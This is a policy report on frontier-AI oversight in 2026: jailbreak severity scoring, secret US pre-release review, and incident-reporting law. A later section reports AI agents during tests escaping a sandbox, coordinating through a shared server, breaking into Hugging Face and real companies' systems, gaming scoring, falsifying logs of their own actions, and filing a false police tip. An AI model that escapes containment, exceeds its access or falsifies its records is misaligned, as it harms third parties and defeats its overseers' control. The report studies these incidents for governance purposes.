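Anthropic said publicly at launch that people would probably find some narrow jailbreaks, and its whole argument was that these were tolerable. The government had never publicly agreed to that. A British offshore operator knows before it starts work that the regulator has accepted its safety case. If the US government did approve Fable, as Anthropic says, it published no record of what it had accepted, and it changed its mind within three days.

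The Commerce Department acted about a day after a warning from another company. Regulators can also act too slowly, as the FAA did after the first 737 MAX crash, when it let the aircraft keep flying despite its own risk analysis. The department's speed would have been admirable if the danger had been as great as officials feared, but they had little time to check, and the order made checking harder. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observes that the order barred foreign safety institutes from the models. One of those institutes, AISI, had done some of the most revealing work on Fable's filters.

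Neither side had an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Security specialists have a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities, but nothing similar existed for jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic has since drafted a system that scores jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
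| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public, or very easy to find |

The scores add up to a level from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it.

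Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would also score zero, since weaker models could do everything in the report. Without that rule, it might have scored fairly high on other criteria, because Anthropic had described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and a method that simple is easy to find and repeat. Officials could dispute the zero by arguing that the technique might unlock more than Amazon had tried. Under the scale, testers could at least check this by using the technique on problems that only Mythos can solve.

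The draft does not specify who would run such a test, who would settle a disputed score, or at what level a government should order a model off the market. For now, Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide its own response. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic was wrong about Amazon's jailbreak, but warned against assuming that the company will be right next time. If a developer scores a dangerous jailbreak at zero, someone outside the company will need the access and skill to show that the score is wrong.

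## GPT-5.6 and the unpublished federal review framework

When the Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 off the market, other officials there were already testing frontier models before release, by agreement with the companies. Two weeks later, the government got OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, without issuing an order. The administration has since written a framework for such reviews but has shown the text only to companies that may take part.

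### Testing by agreement

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

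CAISI's testers mainly look at how a model could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Companies often give them a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what an attacker could do after getting past them. The agreements also allow classified testing, so evaluators can presumably compare a model's answers with secret knowledge of weapons or hacking methods. By May CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

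The results go to CAISI, and presumably also to the developer and other officials, since CAISI's stated aims include "voluntary product improvements" and a clearer understanding in government. Experts from several agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. In its announcement, CAISI did not promise to publish results or name the models it had tested. If CAISI finds a serious weakness in Heron, the developer may repair it or launch anyway, and the public might not hear about it either way.

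CAISI cannot block a release, no statute makes it permanent, and it answers to political appointees. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job.

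### The order of 2 June

The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second kind of review and put different people in charge of it. It gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

They first had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, makes that decision after consulting other officials. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

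The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect important systems.

Because the threshold is secret, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by asking. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised companies to expect this in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, and noted that the order never defines "trusted partners".

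The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose Heron's developer plans to give the model to partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. The government could have Heron from 1 September, two months before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so two days of access would also fit its wording. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

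The order doesn't specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. It gives nobody the power to refuse a release, and it states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

That disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves all the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on one of those laws when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days later, so it could argue that it had not contradicted the order. A company that disagreed could not sue based on the disclaimer, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

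### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials about a month before the launch. Sol, the most capable of its three versions, was strong at hacking tasks. On one benchmark, it was competitive with an earlier preview of Anthropic's Mythos while producing about a third as much text.

OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest cyber-risk threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledges that such tests cannot capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. The company had also run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an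 older Nvidia chip, the A100.

OpenAI's own rules allowed a broad release despite the finding, but the government asked for a narrow one. Two White House offices made the request: the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity, and the office that advises the president on science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the Fable letter, spoke to Sam Altman two days before the launch. According to a source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

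On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the government had approved the companies, and that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether it only told the government which companies were taking part or submitted them for approval.

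OpenAI accepted the limit but objected to it in the same announcement. It said it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", and that the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It complied because it saw the limit as the fastest way to a broad release and as a temporary measure until the June order's framework was ready.

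OpenAI also gives two explanations for the limited launch in its announcement. In one passage, it attributes the limits to the government's request. In another, it says it chose a "phased release" because of the uncertainty in its tests and how much the model's abilities had improved. On social media, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. His account is more believable, since a company has little reason to invent such a disappointment. But someone who read only the second passage would have credited OpenAI's own safety procedure with a restriction that officials had requested.

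The limited phase lasted 13 days. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) dates the broad release to 9 July.

The White House gave a different account that month, saying it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Both accounts can be accurate. No law required OpenAI to get permission, so the White House had no formal permission to grant. But OpenAI had held back at the government's request and went ahead after officials let it know that they had no remaining objection, which anyone in Altman's position would have treated as permission.

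Altman called the process "very productive" in a television interview. His praise is weaker evidence than the objection OpenAI published while its launch was still restricted, because companies that will need the government's goodwill for their next model have good reason to be polite.

### Seven pages dated 31 July

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft in July. On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group of companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

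The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework. When asked about this, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Some of the framework's contents leaked almost at once. People briefed on the August meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The text did not clearly define those capabilities or risks. It required secure storage and detailed logs of who used a model during the review, and several officials would conduct the review instead of a single office. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. That is sensible, because tests of an early version can miss what later training adds, as the FAA's outdated assessment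 of MCAS missed Boeing's changes.

The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, even though nobody can recall these models once they are released. There may be a good reason for this, such as helping American open models compete with Chinese ones, but the administration has not published one.

Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, had written to the administration on 3 August. Their letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), asked nine questions and gave officials 30 days to answer. The senators accepted that the security concerns might be real, but argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They also asked for an account of the model changes officials had pressed companies to make, including those requested informally under threat of export controls. Such informal requests might otherwise go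 unrecorded.

On 7 August, the advocacy group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants and legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It sued on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its complaint, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group argued that the request was urgent because new models were already going through the secret process. Two weeks after the lawsuit, the government released 132 pages, which were almost entirely blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

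On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list that came with the refusal. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under the FOIA exemption for classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Either some of the text is classified after all, or the remark was imprecise. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

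By early November, the framework had leaked in outline, but the government had not published it. The table compares some of the senators' questions with what the public could find out by then.

| The senators' question | What was public by early November |
|---|---|
| What makes a model dangerous enough to restrict? | A classified cyber threshold exists. Axios' sources saw no clear definitions in the framework. |
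| Who decides? | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered. Several unnamed officials carry out the review. |
| Under what legal powers? | The Commerce Department used export controls in June. The record that the government lists on the framework's legal basis is a draft order from May, which it is withholding. |
| Can independent experts help with the tests? | Agencies may share assessments with researchers "as appropriate". |
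| How can a company reply or appeal? | No procedure. The order itself creates no enforceable rights. |
| How do officials record the changes they ask for? | Nothing. |

The policy around the framework has changed since August. At the end of September, AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump in which they promised to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump announced the task force on 4 October, and it has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing AI, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its report is therefore due by about the start of February 2027. There is no public sign that the seven pages have changed, but outsiders could not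 tell if they had.

### American testers first

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Politico reported the request on 24 September and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

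A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also described this as the administration's policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The security argument has some logic. If a new model can find flaws in American government software, officials will want to repair them before more people can use the model, even people at a friendly institute.

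Anthropic seems to have complied with the request. It had released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to AISI, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to partners abroad.

Because AISI tests models only with the companies' consent, a request from Washington was enough to exclude it. The effect depends on how long AISI has to wait. If US agencies finish in a week and AISI then gets its usual time, little is lost. If AISI receives a model only at launch, it can still find weaknesses, but it cannot help fix them before the public has access.

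The request also removes a check on the American testers. AISI had found a partial jailbreak in Fable 5 within hours, and the public learned about it. Two institutes attacking the same model separately are likely to find more than one would, since each might notice what the other missed. Under the unpublished framework, American agencies test first, and the testers whose findings are most likely to reach the public test last or not at all.

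### Voluntary review or licensing

In August the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Officials now decide what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, companies follow government requests because they fear the consequences of refusing.

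The think tank accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it worries that secret powers are easy to abuse. For example, a president could give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold up a company's model while a favoured competitor released its own. No evidence has emerged that anything like this has happened.

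The administration replies that participation is voluntary. The order says it does not create a licensing system, and the White House says it did not approve GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had abilities like those of Mythos, not because they wanted stricter oversight in general. The leaks support part of this defence. The framework will probably not cover open models or companies with less advanced models, whereas a licensing law would normally apply to the whole industry.

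However, the same source said of the limits on GPT-5.6, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber," which describes a rule, even if nobody had written it down.

The government's list of withheld records also supports the think tank's argument, though it appeared only after the argument was made. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, 28 of the 30 records are messages to AI companies identifying the partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, the day before GPT-5.6 went to its 20 companies, and the last 17 September. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. So for nearly three months, companies apparently proposed customers and officials cleared them, which probably makes "approved" a fairer word than "shared".

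It is hardest to judge what would happen to a company that refused. The law firm HSF Kramer advised clients that the framework may be voluntary on its face, but that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out. No developer has publicly tested this by launching a leading model against the government's wishes. OpenAI later submitted its next major model, Astra, for review, according to CBS News. It might have done so even without the threat of export controls, since government testers can find problems that the company has missed.

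The think tank's description seems to me more accurate than the administration's for the few companies with the most capable closed models. A request is hard to call voluntary when it comes two weeks after the same government shut down a competitor's product. The evidence that the government actually controls release dates is weaker, because it consists mainly of one 13-day delay.

"Licensing" may even be too generous a term for the arrangement. Ordinary licensing gives a company known criteria, a written decision and usually a right to appeal against a refusal, none of which were available to a developer in OpenAI's position in June.

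### What the secrecy protects

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models on them and the scores would mean little. If it published an exact threshold, a company could adjust a model to score just below it. The tests may also use attack methods that the government doesn't want to teach anyone, and spies could use a list of the companies holding an unreleased hacking model to work out where to look for it.

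These reasons cover the tests and the partners' names, but they do not obviously cover the rest of the seven-page framework, such as who conducts the review, how long it can last and how a company can respond. A coalition that included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen made this distinction in September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions, but asks for the standards, structure and operating details.

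The European arrangement shows that the rules for review can be public even when companies' reports to the regulator, the AI Office, are confidential. Anyone can read the law, the Code, the filing deadlines and the limits on fines. Outsiders can therefore find out what the Office was supposed to look for in a particular model, though not how it judged that model.

Smaller American developers complain that a company that wasn't invited to the August meeting doesn't know whether its next model might be covered, or how much time to allow for a review. The companies that attended had seen the text, and three had helped edit it. The coalition warned that this could entrench the largest developers.

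The secrecy mostly keeps the public from knowing who made a decision and by what standard. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good or measure the right things. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI published its threshold and explained why the model fell below it. Officials then asked for a limited launch anyway, so they were presumably applying a stricter or different standard. They may have had a secret test result that justified the request, or they may equally have wanted more time because Fable had caught them unprepared two weeks earlier, and outsiders could not tell which from the launch.

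CBS News reported in September that the framework does not require companies to release the results of a review, or even to disclose that they took part. California's law may make a little of this public, because it requires the largest developers to summarise the role of outside evaluators in their risk assessments, but it does not require the government to explain what it asked for.

The uncertainty can also be convenient for both sides. If someone used GPT-5.6 to attack a hospital, OpenAI could point out that the government had examined the model for weeks and raised no objection to its release, and the White House could answer that it had never approved the release.

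## The 2026 incidents during internal testing and use

Outsiders can prepare for a planned release and examine the product afterwards. They can do neither while a company tests a model or uses it for its own work, so the company's procedure is often the only check. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers or misused public websites during such work. The companies took between nine days and roughly four months to discover what had happened, and then usually told those affected within two weeks.

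### How OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, models try to exploit software flaws in practice systems. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards because filters that block hacking would have hidden what the models could do (OpenAI, 2026). The company relied on a closed test environment to keep the models off the internet.

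One server in the environment supplied software to many tests at once. Agents, the separate copies of the models working on the tasks, used it as a message board. They then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to make the scoring system accept a false solution.

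In its August technical report, OpenAI described the testing as routine, which suggests that it needed no special approval. The most important decisions came later, when staff had to judge whether to let the testing continue.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs left notes for each other on the server and got onto the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the server crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw the agents had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route.

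The failure to escalate is easier to blame on procedure than a software flaw nobody knew about. On-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says its existence was not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response when they dealt with the crash eight days later. FAA staff likewise had fragments of information about MCAS that nobody put together. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

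Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's responders did not find credentials matching the stolen ones until after another alert on 19 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

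### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

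Claude's task in each run was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm, supplied the test environments. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Claude came across real systems, treated them as part of the exercise and got in through weak passwords and other basic security flaws. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. It noted in its written reasoning that the system was real but carried on. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

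Anthropic's account does not name anyone who approved the tests or was responsible for checking the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run, and its monitoring was weakest for tests that outside firms ran. Anthropic's staff received no alert, unlike OpenAI's staff, who received one and misjudged it.

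The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer. This is a good argument for requiring companies to publish their incidents, since one company's report showed another where to look.

Anthropic's first count of three incidents was also incomplete. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the company had not fully answered several questions from Congress, including whether it could affirm that there were no others. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and found a fourth, also in a test built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

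Dangerous tests can also go wrong when a public body runs them. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, for which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

### The October report and the false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents, which it considered much less serious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company's models had submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and obtained public data without paying the fee. One incident occurred while a researcher at the company was using Mythos 5 rather than testing it. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a test model had also submitted 20 visa applications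 through a public State Department form. The department processed none of them.

The best-documented case involves Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators.

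The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic's instructions had barred Claude from logging in, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit ordinary forms. Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the false tip. Any list of forbidden actions will leave something out, so a company also needs to check what its models do.

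Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip "unacceptable". Of the 81 days of delay, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip and nine more before it told the police. In the other incidents, too, most of the delay came before the company knew about them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the company told those affected | When the company told the public |
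|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it had still not reached one of them on 30 July | 30 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October, without naming the department |

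### What METR could investigate

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the Hugging Face incident. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but extended it when the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. METR also used OpenAI's models for free, and valued that access at roughly $400,000.

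OpenAI chose the questions and the dates, and it could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so METR could explain in detail how the agents had cooperated but did not assess whether OpenAI's staff had responded properly. OpenAI's account of the decision of 27 June is the only one available to the public.

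METR also disclosed that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction choices, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. METR has since asked companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

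Anthropic promised METR all the transcripts from its July incidents for a similar review. At the end of August, Anthropic still described that review as planned.

### New rules for testing

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Under a new rule, staff on call are supposed to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working out who has the right to pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear before.

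OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That may be true, but staff also received an alert two weeks before the break-in. The outcome would still have depended on how the security team responded to the new alert.

Anthropic paused its cyber tests and resumed them with software that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is closed, to check that the tasks are solvable, and to tell models what they must not do rather than what they supposedly cannot do. In October it also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This constrains its testing, because some tests are less realistic without the internet, but Anthropic imposed the restriction on itself and could lift it without asking anyone.

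### California's deadlines

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The act's definition explains why a state official could say that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. It covers four kinds of incident:

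- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, the act's term for a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to produce such deception

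Nobody died or was injured in any of the 2026 incidents, so only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. METR's findings make its application less clear-cut than the official suggested on 10 August, 16 days before METR published. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful falsifications. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of this kind. The state would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reply that the agents were only pursuing a better score.

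A broader definition would not have led to much earlier disclosure. The 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, and Anthropic told Philadelphia's police within nine days. No reporting deadline applies to the 72 days before discovery. To shorten that period, a law would have to require companies to monitor their tests.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the emergency services office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identified several weaknesses in this duty six months before the July incidents. The office receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify them. A model can also change a good deal between reports, through extra training or access to new tools, and the company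 decides which changes are important enough to disclose. The act requires companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but it does not define the word.

Suppose Heron's developer files a summary on 30 June, three days after its on-call staff dismissed an alert. If nobody told the people who wrote the summary about the alert, they can honestly report that the risk is low.

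It is also unclear how much testing the summaries would cover. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment, in which a working model does useful tasks for the company, from development. By this distinction, the researcher's use of Mythos 5 was internal deployment, but most of the incidents happened in tests. Kwon and Casper note that the boundary is hard to draw when the same work both serves the company and improves the model.

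They argue more broadly that a public release produces outside evidence, such as user complaints and independent research, that internal use does not. The 2026 incidents partly support this. Hugging Face detected its intruder but could not tell that OpenAI was running it, and two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed.

### What was reportable in Europe

The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving their most capable models to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice applies this duty throughout a model's life, including before release, and covers serious cybersecurity breaches. A company that has signed the Code must report such a breach within five days of becoming aware of it.

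*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. The duty to report already applied in July, although the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August.

Some of the doubt probably comes from the act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. As Kwon and Casper point out, the act elsewhere treats a company's own use of an AI system as putting it into service, so the limits of the exemption are uncertain. One of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general sale two days earlier. If the unreleased research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the act did not apply. The false police tip and the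 visa applications probably fall outside the duty because they caused no serious harm.

Organisations harmed by a model have few ways to prompt an inquiry. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A separate channel does, but only from businesses that build products on the model. A hospital that a model had hacked during a test could not use this channel unless it also built products on that model.

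By early December neither California nor the Commission had announced a penalty over a late or missing incident report. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

### The federal reporting demand

Congress's first response to the Hugging Face breach, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not have required OpenAI to report the breach. The bill, introduced on 23 July, cites the breach as an example of AI evading human control. Its reporting duty covers events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that this duty applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft was dated 13 July, before the breach became public, which may explain the mismatch.

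After Anthropic's October report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced on 9 October that AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary). A week later, the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

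According to Aydogan, the October statement called reporting a national security obligation but did not specify a penalty or a means of enforcement. Companies will probably comply anyway, after what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But they can report only what they have found, and the statement gave the government no way to see their tests for itself.

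## Proposals to link company procedures to outside review

In most of the cases so far, the company held the evidence, and outsiders saw only what it chose to show them or what an accident or lawsuit revealed. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would change this. Some would give legal protection to companies that publish certain documents. Others would send in auditors, or station evaluators inside companies and let a government stop a training run. Many of the people proposing these plans would benefit from them.

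### Legal protection in exchange for documents

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which deals with licensed professionals who rely on AI. Suppose a doctor asks the AI system Heron about a dose, gets a wrong answer and harms a patient. The patient could sue the doctor, but not Heron's developer if the developer had met the bill's conditions. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Lummis's office, argued that predictable standards would encourage safer AI and that professionals should take responsibility for their own advice.

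State senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. It would have protected a developer whose model caused or materially enabled a catastrophe. Both this bill and the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) set conditions for protecting developers.

| | RISE Act | SB 3444 |
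|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Errors by an AI product that a licensed professional uses in serving a client | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it |
| What the developer publishes | A description of the product's training data, tests and limits, and the instructions that shape its behaviour, including hidden ones | A safety protocol, and a report on the model's test results at release |
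| Required quality | The description must be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers | The protocol must summarise seven subjects at a high level |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets unrelated to safety, with a written reason for each | Anything needed to protect security, trade secrets or "proprietary information" |
| When the protection fails | Recklessness or wilful misconduct | The developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly |

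Neither bill assigns an agency to evaluate the documents. A judge would review them only after someone had been harmed and sued. Under the RISE Act, the judge could at least compare the developer's description with its competitors', but a description with little detail would qualify if the rest of the industry's were similar. SB 3444 required a company to state "whether and how" it would use outside testers, so a company could have complied by stating that it would not use them. The bill also required the company to follow its protocol only "prior to the release". On a literal reading, Heron's developer could have cut its monitoring staff the week after launch and kept the protection, unless a court found that reckless.

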